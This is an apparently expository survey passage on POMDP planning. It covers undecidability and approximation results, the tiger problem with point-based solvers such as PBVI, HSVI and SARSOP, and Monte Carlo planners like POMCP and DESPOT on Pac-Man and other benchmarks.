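*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) applied these results to planning. It proved that no algorithm can decide whether some plan succeeds with probability above a given threshold. It also proved that the corresponding problems for discounted, total and average reward, and for avoiding bad states, are undecidable. This answered a question that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had left open.

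Rewards can encode the goal. If the agent earns one point when it first reaches the goal, its expected total reward is its probability of getting there. If it earns one point for every step it spends at the goal, its expected long-run average reward equals that probability. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) uses these two constructions to show that the "at least K" and "more than K" questions are both undecidable, even with a single observation.

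The table adds results from *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) and *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). Total reward here assumes that no reward is negative.

| Objective | Exact threshold problem | Can an algorithm approximate the optimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward | "More than K" is undecidable; "at least K" is open | Yes |
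| Total reward | Undecidable | No |
| Average reward | Undecidable | No |
| Probability of reaching a goal | Undecidable | No |
| Probability of staying safe forever | Undecidable | Yes |
| Reaching a goal with probability 1 | Decidable, EXP-complete | Does not apply |

A planner can still compute the best probability of reaching a goal within N steps, for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on. These probabilities rise toward the optimum, but the planner has no general way to tell when they are close enough to stop. If a formula gave an N for which the error was always below 1/6, the planner could tell optimal probabilities above 2/3 from those below 1/3, which Condon and Lipton proved impossible. The number of steps required therefore grows faster than any computable function of the input length. Fijalkow and colleagues mention two verification programs, PRISM and Storm, that compute correct lower and upper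 bounds on the optimum, but in general the bounds are not guaranteed to meet.

Staying safe is easier to approximate because we can compute a minimum rate at which an agent in danger fails. A set of states is secure if an agent that knows only that it is somewhere in the set can stay safe forever. Suppose that, for every secure set, the agent's belief gives more than 1% probability to states outside it. Then, whatever the agent does, it has at least a computable positive probability of failing within a computable number of steps. Its chance of surviving this repeatedly shrinks toward zero, so after enough steps it has almost certainly either failed or reached a belief that gives at least 99% probability to a secure set. The planner can stop looking ahead at that point.

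Whether the agent can reach a goal with probability 1 is decidable because the answer depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. The planner only has to track the set of states the agent might be in, and n states give at most 2^n − 1 such sets, or 15 in the corridor. Asadi and colleagues list the question of whether the agent can come arbitrarily close to probability 1 as undecidable. The answer to that question can depend on exact probabilities. In the process with the left and right sides, it depends on whether A(w) is above or below 0.5. When A(w) = 0.51, the agent can get as close to certainty as it likes but never reaches it.

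With a more complicated goal, it can also be undecidable whether the agent can succeed with probability 1. One such goal is that from some point on, the agent never visits a bad state again. Chatterjee and colleagues showed that the problem for this goal becomes EXP-complete if the agent must have finite memory.

### Cutting off the tail

A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t. The discounted problem is also undecidable, even though rewards in the distant future hardly matter.

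A small change to the automaton shows why it is. Let "stop" pay +1 in an accepting state and −1 in any other. An agent that plays a word of n letters and then stops earns

γ^n · (2A(w) − 1)

on average, and an agent that never stops earns 0. The optimum is above 0 exactly when some word has A(w) > 1/2. Discounting shrinks the reward but never changes its sign, so deciding whether the optimum is more than 0 is as hard as the emptiness problem.

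The optimum is nevertheless easy to approximate in principle. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything after the first N steps adds at most γ^N/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95 and a permitted error of 0.01, we need

0.95^N / 0.05 ≤ 0.01, or 0.95^N ≤ 0.0005

The smallest such N is 149, so the planner can solve the problem with a horizon of that many steps and get within 0.01 of the true optimum. It needs 917 steps with γ = 0.99 and 11,508 with γ = 0.999.

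The two results are consistent because the undecidable question can depend on extremely small differences in value. Suppose that γ = 0.95 and the only word with A(w) > 1/2 has 1,000 letters and an acceptance probability of 0.9. Playing it earns about 4 × 10^−23. An approximation to within 0.01 is near zero whether or not such a word exists, and is correct in both cases.

A planner can also keep improving its approximation until the error is smaller than the difference between the optimum and K, which is enough to determine which is larger. This process runs forever only if the optimum is exactly K. In the threshold problem, the question is whether the optimum is at least K, and Latha and colleagues list that version as open for discounted reward. The automaton above doesn't settle it, because an agent can always earn at least 0 by never stopping.

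The abstract of the 1999 paper by Madani and colleagues gets this point wrong. It lists several objectives, including discounted reward, and then states that the results "apply to corresponding approximation problems as well". The journal version, Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, limits the claim to undiscounted objectives. Even this narrower claim is too broad if it includes avoiding bad states, since Fijalkow and colleagues report that the probability of staying safe can be approximated in every POMDP.

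Approximating the discounted optimum is possible but can still take a great deal of computation. In the corridor, a horizon of 149 steps gives about 7 × 10^44 histories, and the finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete in general.

### When the agent learns the state

The undecidability proofs rely on random outcomes that the agent never observes and that accumulate over time. In the three-state automaton, each letter may or may not move the process, and the agent never finds out whether it did. Two recent lines of work identify classes of POMDPs in which these hidden outcomes can't accumulate indefinitely. For both classes, an algorithm can approximate the probability of reaching a goal.

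One example is revealing POMDPs, in which the agent has some chance at each step of seeing the exact state. In the process with the left and right sides, an agent that sometimes sees where it is can wait until it sees "left" and then check.

Asadi and colleagues proved that an exponential-time algorithm can approximate the optimum for these POMDPs. After any history, at least one action preserves the agent's best chance of success. If the agent chooses at random among such actions, it has at least a probability q of learning within some number of steps n that it has reached the goal or that the goal is out of reach. After k blocks of n steps, the outcome is still unsettled with probability at most (1 − q)^k. If q were 0.1, 44 blocks would bring this below 0.01. As with discounting, the planner therefore only has to solve a problem with a finite horizon, which it does approximately on a finite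 set of beliefs. An optimal policy always exists in these POMDPs, so an agent that can get arbitrarily close to probability 1 of reaching the goal can also reach it with probability 1.

Fijalkow and colleagues study what they call posterior-deterministic POMDPs, in which the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. The number of states the agent considers possible therefore never grows, and once the agent knows the state, it will always know it.

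The corridor does not have this property. A robot on the star that tries to move east sees a blank cell whether it lands on cell 4 or slips back to cell 2. If the robot also had a sensor that reported whether each move went the intended way, its current cell and the sensor reading would determine the next cell. The robot might still not know where it started, but it would begin with three possible positions and never have more.

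The algorithm for this class builds a tree of beliefs and computes a lower and an upper bound on the optimum. The difficult case is an agent that can stay among the same few sets of possible states forever. There are then two possibilities:

- Some action gives different observations, or the same ones with different frequencies, depending on the true state. By repeating it, the agent can become as sure as it likes about which group of states it is in. The planner can then drop the unlikely states at a small cost in accuracy.
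- No action distinguishes the states. Fijalkow and colleagues show that the agent can then reach only finitely many beliefs, and the planner can examine them all.

The two bounds converge because lost information never has to be recovered. The class includes every POMDP with deterministic transitions, even those with noisy observations, and a version of the tiger problem, which a later section covers.

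It also includes problems in which the agent sees the state but does not know which of several environments it is in, as long as it has a probability for each. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) gives the example of a deck with three cards, two of one type and one of the other. The player draws a card, puts it back and can repeat this any number of times before guessing which type is in the majority. Suppose the player initially assigns a probability of 3/4 to type 2 being in the majority. Drawing a card of type 2 raises this to 6/7, and drawing one of type 1 lowers it to 3/5.

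With enough draws, the player can get as close to certainty as it likes, but it can never be certain. If it starts at even odds and keeps drawing until one type is ahead by seven draws, it guesses correctly with probability 128/129, after about 21 draws on average.

A single draw can make the player less sure, as the fall from 3/4 to 3/5 shows, but the player's uncertainty never increases on average. Bordais and Raskin measure uncertainty by entropy and prove that every POMDP with this property can be converted into a problem with several fixed environments, though the conversion may make it exponentially larger. They approximate the optimum for problems with fixed environments in polynomial space if the input probabilities are written in unary, and in exponential space otherwise.

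## The tiger problem and point-based planning

Since 2003, planners have found good policies for some POMDPs with hundreds of states in minutes or seconds, although the finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete. These planners compute values only at a sample of beliefs. The tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues use as their main example, is small enough to show how this works.

### Two doors

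An agent stands in front of two closed doors. A tiger is behind one and a reward is behind the other, and both arrangements are equally likely. At each step the agent can open the left door, open the right door or listen. It gains 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger. It loses 1 point for listening, and then hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Whenever the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the game goes on.

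Let p be the agent's probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right door is worth 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100 points on average, which is −45 at even odds. A growl from the left raises p to 0.85, but opening the right door is still worth −6.5. A second growl from the left raises p to

0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.970

and opening the right door is now worth about +6.7. If the second growl comes from the right instead, p returns to 0.5. The belief therefore depends only on how many more growls the agent has heard on one side than on the other since it last opened a door.

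With one step left, the agent should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is, because opening a door with 90% certainty is worth −1 on average, the same as listening. With two steps left, listening first is always at least as good as opening, since the agent can use what it hears before it opens a door. With three steps left and even odds, the best policy is to listen twice, then open a door if the growls agree and listen again if they don't. This policy earns 2.72 points on average.

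When there is no deadline and later rewards are discounted, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the agent should listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. This takes about 2.7 listens on average, and the agent then picks the right door 97% of the time. If listening is only 65% accurate, the agent needs a lead of five, so it has to remember more even though the problem has the same number of states, actions and observations.

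### Plans as straight lines

A conditional plan is a policy for the steps that remain. Its value at a belief is the average of its values in the two states, weighted by p and 1 − p. Plotted against p, the value of a plan is therefore a straight line. With one step left there are three plans:

- listen: −1
- open the right door: 110p − 100
- open the left door: 10 − 110p

The optimal value at each p is the height of the highest line. With more states, the lines become planes or hyperplanes, but the optimal value for a finite horizon is still the maximum of finitely many linear functions. Solvers store each function as a list of its plan's value in each state, called an α-vector.

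Exact value iteration builds these functions one step at a time. A two-step plan consists of an action and a one-step plan to follow after each possible observation. With three actions, two observations and three one-step plans, there are 3 × 3² = 27 two-step plans. If the planner keeps them all, there are 3 × 27² = 2,187 three-step plans and about 14.3 million four-step plans. In general, n plans of one length produce |A| · n^|O| plans that are one step longer.

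Only five of the 27 plans are best for any belief about where the tiger is. For example, listening and then opening the door the growl came from is worth −84.5 whichever side the tiger is on, while listening twice is worth −2. A planner can find the other 22 plans by linear programming and discard them, which leaves only 3 × 5² = 75 three-step plans to consider. Seven of those remain after the same pruning.

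Pruning doesn't make exact planning easy in general. Kaelbling and colleagues note that no known algorithm performs a step of value iteration in time polynomial in the size of the model and the numbers of useful plans before and after the step. Such an algorithm would mean that NP equals RP, a class of problems that fast randomized algorithms can solve. Most theorists think the two classes differ.

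### One belief at a time

A point-based planner avoids building all the plans. It picks a belief and finds the best plan for that belief alone, using the linear functions it already has for the remaining steps. This operation is called a backup. Suppose that the agent has two steps left and p = 0.85:

1. The planner computes the next belief for each action and observation. Listening leads to p = 0.970 after a growl from the left and to p = 0.5 after a growl from the right. Opening a door always leads to p = 0.5.
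2. At each next belief, it finds the highest of the three one-step lines. At 0.970 this is "open the right door", worth 6.68, and at 0.5 it is "listen", worth −1.
3. It combines these choices into one plan for each first action. The growl comes from the left with probability 0.745, so listening is worth −1 + 0.745 × 6.68 + 0.255 × (−1) = 3.72. Opening the right door first is worth −7.5, and opening the left door first is worth −84.5.
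4. It keeps the line of the best plan. Here the plan is to listen, then open the right door after a growl from the left and listen again after a growl from the right. This is worth 7.35 if the tiger is on the left and −16.85 if it is on the right, so the line is 24.2p − 16.85.

The planner optimized this plan for only one belief, but the plan has a known value at every belief. At p = 0.9, for example, it earns 4.93. The maximum of the stored lines is therefore always a lower bound on the optimum. Each backup adds at most one line, so there are never more lines than sampled beliefs.

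Backups at p = 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85 produce three of the five useful two-step lines. The other two matter only when the agent is more than 98% sure where the tiger is. An agent that starts at even odds can't be that sure after one growl, so these three backups are enough to compute the exact value of the three-step problem, 2.72. For ten steps there are about 10^488 policies, but an agent that starts at even odds can reach at most 19 beliefs.

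### PBVI, HSVI and SARSOP

Joelle Pineau, Geoffrey Gordon and Sebastian Thrun published point-based value iteration (PBVI) in 2003. It backs up the value function at a set of beliefs the agent can reach from its starting belief, then adds more reachable beliefs and repeats. Its error bound depends on how densely the sampled beliefs cover the reachable ones.

Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), which Trey Smith and Reid Simmons published in 2004, adds an upper bound on the optimum. In the tiger problem with a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that could see the tiger would earn 10 points at every step, for a discounted total of 200, so 200 is an upper bound. An agent that always listened would earn −20, which is a lower bound. The optimum is about 19.4. HSVI uses the two bounds to choose which beliefs to back up next. Fijalkow and colleagues report that the gap between the bounds is guaranteed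 to become arbitrarily small when rewards are discounted. A user can stop the solver at any time and know from the gap how far from optimal the policy could be.

SARSOP ("successive approximations of the reachable space under optimal policies"), which Hanna Kurniawati, David Hsu and Wee Sun Lee published in 2008, concentrates on a smaller set of beliefs. Many beliefs are reachable only through suboptimal actions, and a planner does not need accurate values for them. The beliefs reachable under optimal policies are not known in advance, so the solver uses its current bounds to estimate which they are and prunes the rest.

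A benchmark called Tag shows how quickly these methods improved. A robot chases a target that tends to move away from it on a grid of 29 cells, and it sees the target only when both are in the same cell. With 870 states, Tag was among the largest problems anyone had attempted when the PBVI paper introduced it. Two years later, Smith and Simmons solved it approximately in under a minute, as Hsu, Lee and Rong recount in *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?* (2007). Their own solver, a forerunner of SARSOP, took less than 5 seconds. It was 5 to 10 times as fast as the best existing solver on some other test problems and competitive on the rest. By then, point-based solvers had also found reasonably good policies for problems with hundreds of thousands of states.

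In 2026 Fijalkow and colleagues still counted PBVI and HSVI among the most successful practical algorithms for POMDPs and described scalability as the remaining difficulty for discounted problems.

None of this contradicts the hardness theorems. The solvers only approximate, and Lusena and colleagues proved that approximation can be PSPACE-hard too, but their result concerns horizons that grow with the input. If the discount factor, the permitted error and the range of rewards are fixed, the number of steps the planner has to look ahead is also fixed, and the running time is polynomial in the size of the model. However, the number of steps appears in the exponent, and it was 149 in the earlier example with γ = 0.95.

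Point-based solvers usually do much better than this, but their guarantees depend on how many beliefs they need, which can grow exponentially with the number of states. A time of 5 seconds on Tag is therefore evidence only about Tag and similar problems.

### Counting the beliefs that matter

Hsu and colleagues studied what makes a problem like Tag easy. They measured the distance between two beliefs by adding up the absolute differences between their probabilities. The δ-covering number of a set of beliefs is the smallest number of points such that every belief in the set is within δ of one of those points.

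Beliefs that are close together have similar values. If no reward is larger than R in absolute value, the optimal values of two beliefs at distance δ differ by at most Rδ/(1 − γ). A planner can therefore search the tree of future beliefs and, whenever it comes within δ of a belief that it has already evaluated at the same depth, reuse the old value. If it stops at depth h, the total error is at most

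γRδ/(1 − γ)² + γ^h R/(1 − γ)

where the first term comes from reusing values and the second from stopping early. Hsu and colleagues use this to prove that a planner can approximate the optimum at the starting belief in time proportional to h times the square of the covering number of the reachable beliefs. The theorem treats the numbers of states, actions and observations as constants and uses a radius of δ/2 for the covering number.

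In the tiger problem with γ = 0.95, an error of at most 1 point requires δ to be about 0.000013 and h to be 162. Even at this spacing, 15 beliefs cover every belief the agent can reach, because the belief is almost exactly 0 or 1 once the agent has heard seven more growls from one side than from the other. The planner therefore expands at most 15 beliefs at each depth, or about 2,400 in total.

The robot in Tag always knows its own position, so only the target's position is uncertain. Hsu and colleagues found that the reachable beliefs span at least 860 dimensions, so the number of dimensions doesn't explain why Tag is easy. But each of these beliefs either lies in one of 29 sets with only 29 dimensions each or is one of 29 beliefs in which the robot has tagged the target. This gives a covering number of at most 30 · (30/δ)^30. For δ = 0.1 that is about 6 × 10^75, compared with about 10^3427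 for 870 unrestricted dimensions counted the same way. The theorem explains why Tag is much easier than its number of states suggests, but the bound is still too large to explain why Tag can be solved in 5 seconds.

Hsu and colleagues proved that approximating the optimum is NP-hard even when an optimal policy reaches only a few beliefs, which are the ones SARSOP focuses on. Their proof uses a searcher who has to find a hidden target in a graph. The best route visits every vertex once if the graph's edges allow it, and finding such a route is a standard NP-complete problem. An agent that follows the route passes through only a few beliefs, but the planner has to find the route first. The discount factor in these instances approaches 1 as the graph grows. Given a set of points that covers the beliefs on an optimal route, the planner can approximate the optimum in polynomial time.

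The formula game from the section on fixed deadlines can have a very large covering number. Suppose the formula contains 40 separate copies of the clauses (x or y) and (not x or not y), and the coins set all 40 y-variables before the agent sets any x. Each sequence of coins makes a different set of clauses true, so the agent can reach 2^40 (about 10^12) different beliefs, all at least 0.05 apart.

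Yet this formula is easy, because the agent can always set each x to the opposite of its y. A small covering number guarantees that approximate planning is manageable, but a problem with a large one can still be easy.

### Informative observations

Another way to limit the work is to assume that every observation reveals something about the state. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) express this with a constant κ in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*. A POMDP is κ-observable if, for any two beliefs, the distance between the probability distributions they imply for the next observation is at least κ times the distance between the beliefs. For example, a sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has κ = 1/2.

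In such a POMDP, old information soon stops mattering. Suppose that one agent starts with p = 0.5 in the tiger problem and another with p = 0.9. After three growls from the left, their beliefs are 0.9945 and 0.9994. Golowich and colleagues prove that the expected difference between two such agents shrinks exponentially, however the state moves. A planner can therefore consider only policies that depend on the last L actions and observations, where L grows with the logarithm of the problem size. For an error of at most ε, the running time is

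T · (|O||A|)^(C · log(|S|T/ε)/κ⁴)

for some constant C. This is called quasi-polynomial, because the exponent is not fixed but grows only logarithmically. A running time of n^(log₂ n) is about 10^30 for n = 1,000, compared with about 10^301 for 2^n.

The theorem describes how running time grows but does not provide a practical solver. With κ = 1/2, the proof's convergence rate is so low that its measure of the difference could take about 10^13 steps to halve. Real beliefs, like those in the example, often converge much faster.

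Golowich and colleagues also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm exists if the exponential time hypothesis is true. The hypothesis states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^o(n) time, which grows more slowly than every exponential. In their hard instances, the agent has to satisfy a randomly chosen clause in each of many trials, using a sensor that shows the true state with probability κ and a random state otherwise. In a few trials the sensor never shows the true state, and the agent is then sure to succeed only if the values it gives the variables satisfy every clause. With enough trials, the optimum is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1/2 if it isn't. If the 3-SAT algorithms announced in October 2026 turn out to be correct and run in 2^o(n) time, the hypothesis is false and this argument no longer rules out a polynomial-time algorithm.

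The condition has to hold for all pairs of beliefs, not just pairs of states. Golowich and colleagues construct a POMDP in which each clause has two versions, with observations drawn from opposite halves of a list. Any two states have clearly different observation probabilities, but an agent that considers both versions of a clause equally likely expects to observe each item on the list with the same probability, whichever clause it is. Under the same hypothesis, approximate planning for such POMDPs again takes exponential time if the permitted error is small enough.

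The original formula game fails the observability condition, with κ = 0, because the agent sees the coins but gets the same observations from two states that differ only in the hidden clause. If the agent instead sees the exact state with probability 1/2 at every step, κ is at least 1/2. Bovy and colleagues showed that finding an exactly optimal policy for this version is PSPACE-complete. However, finding a near-optimal policy takes only quasi-polynomial time.

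Many easy problems violate observability too. The corridor has κ = 0 because three of its cells look alike. In the tiger problem, listening gives κ = 0.7, but the observation after opening a door gives no information about the tiger's new position, so κ is 0 there as well.

*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) replaces observability with a weaker condition. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some rule can use the latest observation alone to guess the state correctly with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. In the corridor, the rule can guess cell 3 when the agent sees the star and otherwise pick one of the three blank cells at random, so ρ = 1/3. In the tiger problem ρ is 1/2, because after opening a door the agent can still guess at random which of the two doors hides the tiger.

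Here the planner doesn't need old information to fade. Suppose it makes such a guess at every step. In the corridor, the chance that 20 guesses in a row are wrong is (2/3)^20, or about 0.0003. The planner could compute the belief from the last correct guess onward and ignore everything earlier, but it doesn't know which guess that was, so it keeps a probability for each of the last L steps. These probabilities and the recent actions and observations are enough to approximate the belief. For any fixed ρ, the running time is again quasi-polynomial, with an exponent proportional to 1/ρ.

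Every observable POMDP is decodable, with a ρ of at least a constant times κ². Decodability is also easier to check, since Dobson and colleagues show that a linear program finds the best ρ in polynomial time, while finding the best κ is NP-hard.

The formula game is decodable only with a very small ρ. With m clauses that all look the same, no rule can guess each of them correctly with probability above 1/m. The exponent in the running time therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of clauses, and the guarantee is no longer quasi-polynomial.

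## Monte Carlo planning in partially observable Pac-Man

Point-based solvers store lists with one number per state, so they can't handle the version of Pac-Man that Silver and Veness introduced in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (2010), which has about 10^56 states. Their planner, POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning), avoids listing the states by simulating many random continuations of the current game and picking the move that did best on average.

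### The game

Pac-Man moves through a 17 × 19 maze with four ghosts and randomly placed food pellets. He loses 1 point for each step and gains 10 for each pellet. If he touches a ghost, he loses 100 points and the game ends, unless he has eaten one of four power pills in the last 15 steps, in which case he eats the ghost and gains 25. Ghosts that come within five cells chase him, or run away if he has eaten a pill.

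At each step, the player gets ten yes-or-no signals instead of seeing the maze. They indicate whether a ghost is in line of sight in each of the four directions, whether there is a wall on each side, whether a ghost is within two cells, and whether there is food in a neighboring cell. This gives 1,024 possible observations and, with four possible moves per step, about 10^36 possible histories after ten steps.

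The food accounts for most of the 10^56 states. If about 150 cells are open and each may or may not hold a pellet, there are 2^150 (about 10^45) pellet layouts. There are also about 10^11 ways to place Pac-Man and the ghosts in those cells. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) gives 10^60 states for its partially observable Pac-Man. Counting the ghosts' directions and the time left on a power pill would explain most of the difference. With either figure, no computer could store a belief as a table.

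### How POMCP chooses a move

POMCP replaces the probability tables with a simulator, a program that takes a state and a move and returns a next state, an observation and a reward. For Pac-Man, the game's code can serve as the simulator. POMCP represents the belief by particles, which are sample states, each describing a complete maze. If 300 of 1,000 particles have a ghost around the next corner, the agent estimates a 30% probability that a ghost is there.

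The planner builds a search tree in which each node stands for a history and stores a visit count and an average reward. One simulation goes as follows:

1. POMCP draws a particle at random and starts the simulated game from that state.
2. As long as the simulated history is in the tree, it picks moves by the selection rule below, and the simulator supplies the observations.
3. When it reaches a history that is not yet in the tree, it adds one node and finishes the game with a simple default policy, such as random moves. This part is called a rollout. It stops when the discount factor has shrunk later rewards to below 1% of their value, which takes about 90 steps with γ = 0.95.
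4. It updates the averages along the path and leaves a copy of the simulated state at each history it passed through.

As in the tree walk for fixed deadlines, the nodes stand for histories rather than states, so simulations with ghosts in different places contribute to the same averages.

The selection rule has to balance moves that have done well against moves it has rarely tried. Write h for the history, N(h) for its visit count, and N(ha) and V(ha) for the count and average reward of move a. POMCP picks the move with the highest value of

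V(ha) + c · √(ln N(h) / N(ha))

Suppose that after 1,000 visits, "west" has 900 tries and an average of 50, "north" has 20 tries and an average of 30, and c = 100. West scores 50 + 8.8 = 58.8 and north scores 30 + 58.8 = 88.8, so the next simulation goes north. If north keeps averaging 30, its score falls below west's once it has about 84 tries in total. This rule is called UCT ("upper confidence bounds applied to trees"), and programs for Go used it before POMCP did.

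When the search time runs out, the agent makes the move with the highest average return and receives a real observation. The node for that move and observation becomes the new root, and the particles stored there become the new belief. POMCP discards the rest of the tree and starts searching again.

With hand-written advice, such as to avoid visible ghosts, POMCP averaged over 300 points per game, while a planner that ran rollouts from each move but built no tree averaged 230. Without the advice, the scores were 260 and 130. Nobody knows the optimal score, so these numbers only compare planners. *Efficient Learning and Planning with Compressed Predictive States* (2013) reports that treating the game as fully observable already gave very good results, so the scores are also weak evidence of how well the planners handle hidden information. Because food is plentiful and the agent can sense it,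 the paper introduced a harder version with less food, in which the agent cannot sense where the food is.

### The cost of sampling

Sampling can work in such a large game for the same reason that a poll can work in a large country. The error of an average depends on the number of samples and how much the values vary, not on the size of the population. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002) used this to prove a guarantee for near-optimal planning in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*. Their algorithm is for MDPs, but a POMDP becomes an MDP if we treat each history as a state.

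From the current state, the algorithm calls the simulator C times for each of k actions. It repeats this from every resulting state, down to depth H. Then it works backward, averaging over the samples and taking the best action at each level. The running time is proportional to (kC)^H and does not depend on the number of states. With 4 actions, 10 samples and depth 10, the tree has 40^10 leaves, or about 10^16. At a million leaves per second, the search would take over 300 years.

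The proof requires far more than 10 samples. If rewards are at most 1, γ = 0.95 and the permitted error is 1 point out of a possible 20, the formulas of Kearns and colleagues give a depth of 203 and about 10^13 samples per action. Taking fewer samples at deeper levels, where discounting makes errors matter less, reduces the running time to its square root, but it is still exponential in the horizon.

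They also proved that exponential growth is unavoidable for a planner that has only a simulator. Their example is a binary tree of depth H with a reward at one randomly chosen leaf. Nothing along the way indicates where the reward is, so the planner has to try on the order of 2^H paths, or about 10^27 for H = 90.

### Slow convergence and lost particles

POMCP avoids building the full tree by spending most of its simulations on moves that look good. Silver and Veness proved that its value estimates still converge to the optimal values for any finite horizon, if the exploration constant c is suitable and the belief is exact. But convergence can be extremely slow when a good plan looks bad at first.

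*DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a small problem. A person in the dark starts near one end of a bridge with ten positions. Each step loses 1 point, and calling for rescue loses 20 points plus the current position number. The best plan is to keep walking, which scores −7.40 after discounting. There are fewer than 177,147 plans of up to ten steps, so a computer could try them all. POMCP scored −20, the value of calling for rescue immediately. Its default policy was to call for rescue, so from position 0 a simulated step forward was worth −20.95. Walking only looks better once the search tree includes nearly the whole crossing.

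*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) had analyzed a similar trap. In its example, the agent can leave at any of D steps, and each exit gives slightly less reward than the one before, but staying to the end gives the most. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) fixed an oversight in the original proof. By its formula, UCT with D = 16 needs at least e^32 simulations (about 8 × 10^13) before it first reaches the best outcome, although there are only 65,536 sequences of 16 moves. (The paper prints a much larger number, e^(e^25), but at this depth its formula has only one exponential.) With D = 20, the exponent alone is above 10^14. The paper also proves a weaker but still doubly exponential bound for the selection rule of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs.

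Many real problems have rewards that are hard to find, though few are built to mislead the planner. *POrTAL* (2025), a paper on robot planning, notes that few of POMCP's rollouts receive any reward in complex tasks with long horizons, so POMCP needs many more samples.

POMCP's particle approximation of the belief can also fail. Silver and Veness also tested POMCP on Battleship, where the player fires at hidden ships on a 10 × 10 grid. The game has about 10^18 states, so a few thousand particles almost certainly don't include the true layout. Each shot eliminates the particles inconsistent with the result, and the ships never move, so eventually no particles may be left, a problem called particle deprivation.

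POMCP remedies this by altering old particles to create new ones. In Battleship it swaps ships. In Pac-Man it moves one or two ghosts to random cells and keeps the new particle if it agrees with the latest observation, even if the particle contradicts earlier observations. The resulting belief is approximate, and the convergence theorem does not cover it.

### How DESPOT limits the search

Ye and colleagues' planner, DESPOT, fixes its random outcomes in advance by drawing K scenarios, each with a starting state and a sequence of random numbers. The simulator always produces the same game from the same scenario and list of moves. DESPOT's search tree includes every move but only the observations that occur in some scenario, so a tree of depth D has on the order of |A|^D · K nodes. With 4 actions, depth 10 and 500 scenarios, that is about 5 × 10^8, compared with 10^16 for sparse sampling.

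DESPOT usually builds only part of this tree. Like HSVI, it keeps lower and upper bounds on the achievable reward, in this case for each node. It gets the lower bound by running a default policy. As it moves down the tree, it follows the move with the highest upper bound, then the observation with the most excess uncertainty. The search stops when the bounds at the root are close enough or time runs out. In the bridge example, the upper bound keeps the search from ruling out walking before examining it, and DESPOT finds the best plan.

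A small set of scenarios can also mislead the planner. In another test, an adventurer decides whether to drive toward a treasure, with a 50% chance of wrecking the vehicle on each move. Staying put is best. A noisy sensor reports the treasure's value as one of 50 possible readings, so 500 scenarios leave only a handful for each reading. In some of these groups the vehicle happens to survive, and the planner chose to drive on in about half of its first moves. DESPOT counters this by subtracting a penalty proportional to the policy's size from its estimated value. The penalty raised the average score from −6.06 to the optimal 0 in this test, and from 270 to 318 in Pac-Man.

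The penalty comes from a theorem that if some near-optimal policy π has |π| decision points, then on the order of |π| · ln(|π||A||O|) scenarios are enough for DESPOT to do nearly as well. However, a policy that reacts differently to many observations has exponentially many decision points, so K, the number of scenarios, has to be exponentially large too. Kearns, Mansour and Ng, in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, had earlier proved bounds for choosing from a restricted class of policies, and these bounds can be finite even for infinitely large POMDPs.

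Ye and colleagues gave the online planners one second per move and compared them with SARSOP, the point-based solver from the previous section. A dash means SARSOP could not run because the problem was too large.

| Problem | States | SARSOP | POMCP | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10 | −7.40 | −20.00 | −7.40 |
| Tag | 870 | −6.03 | −7.14 | −6.23 |
| Laser Tag (about 1.5 million observations) | 4,830 | – | −19.58 | −8.45 |
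| RockSample, 11 rocks | 247,808 | 21.56 | 18.10 | 21.75 |
| RockSample, 15 rocks | 7,372,800 | – | 12.23 | 18.64 |
| Pac-Man | about 10^56 | – | 294 | 318 |

In RockSample, a rover has to find out which rocks are worth collecting. Silver and Veness had reported higher POMCP scores (20.01 and 15.32) for the two versions in the table, so part of DESPOT's lead in RockSample may be due to differences in setup. In Pac-Man, both planners used the same default policy.

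DESPOT's score depends heavily on that policy, which scores 81 on its own. When DESPOT used random moves instead, it scored between 202 and 285, depending on the upper bound, and with a policy of always going north it scored below zero.

### A policy that nobody writes down

An online planner computes only the part of its policy that it needs. In ten steps of Pac-Man, it plans from only ten of about 10^36 possible histories. *Unsupervised Active Visual Search with Monte Carlo planning under Uncertain Detections* (2023) points out that this is why POMCP can handle such large problems.

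In a sense the program still defines a complete policy, because it would return some move after any history. (By Corollary 1 of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, a fast program of this kind most likely can't be optimal for every POMDP.) But designers can learn what it would do after a particular history only by running it from there, and a second run may return a different move because the samples differ. They therefore can't inspect the policy before using it, and they estimate its value by playing many complete games. A point-based solver, by contrast, produces a stored policy with a lower bound on its value. Its agent can also act almost instantly, while an online planner has to search again before every move.

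A planner can combine the two methods by computing a rough policy in advance and using it as the default policy at the edge of the online search.

### Faster hardware and learned simulators

POMCP is still widely used, according to *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026), and much recent work tries to run this kind of search on parallel hardware. This is difficult because UCT's choice in one simulation depends on the counts from earlier ones, so parallel simulations have to keep coordinating.

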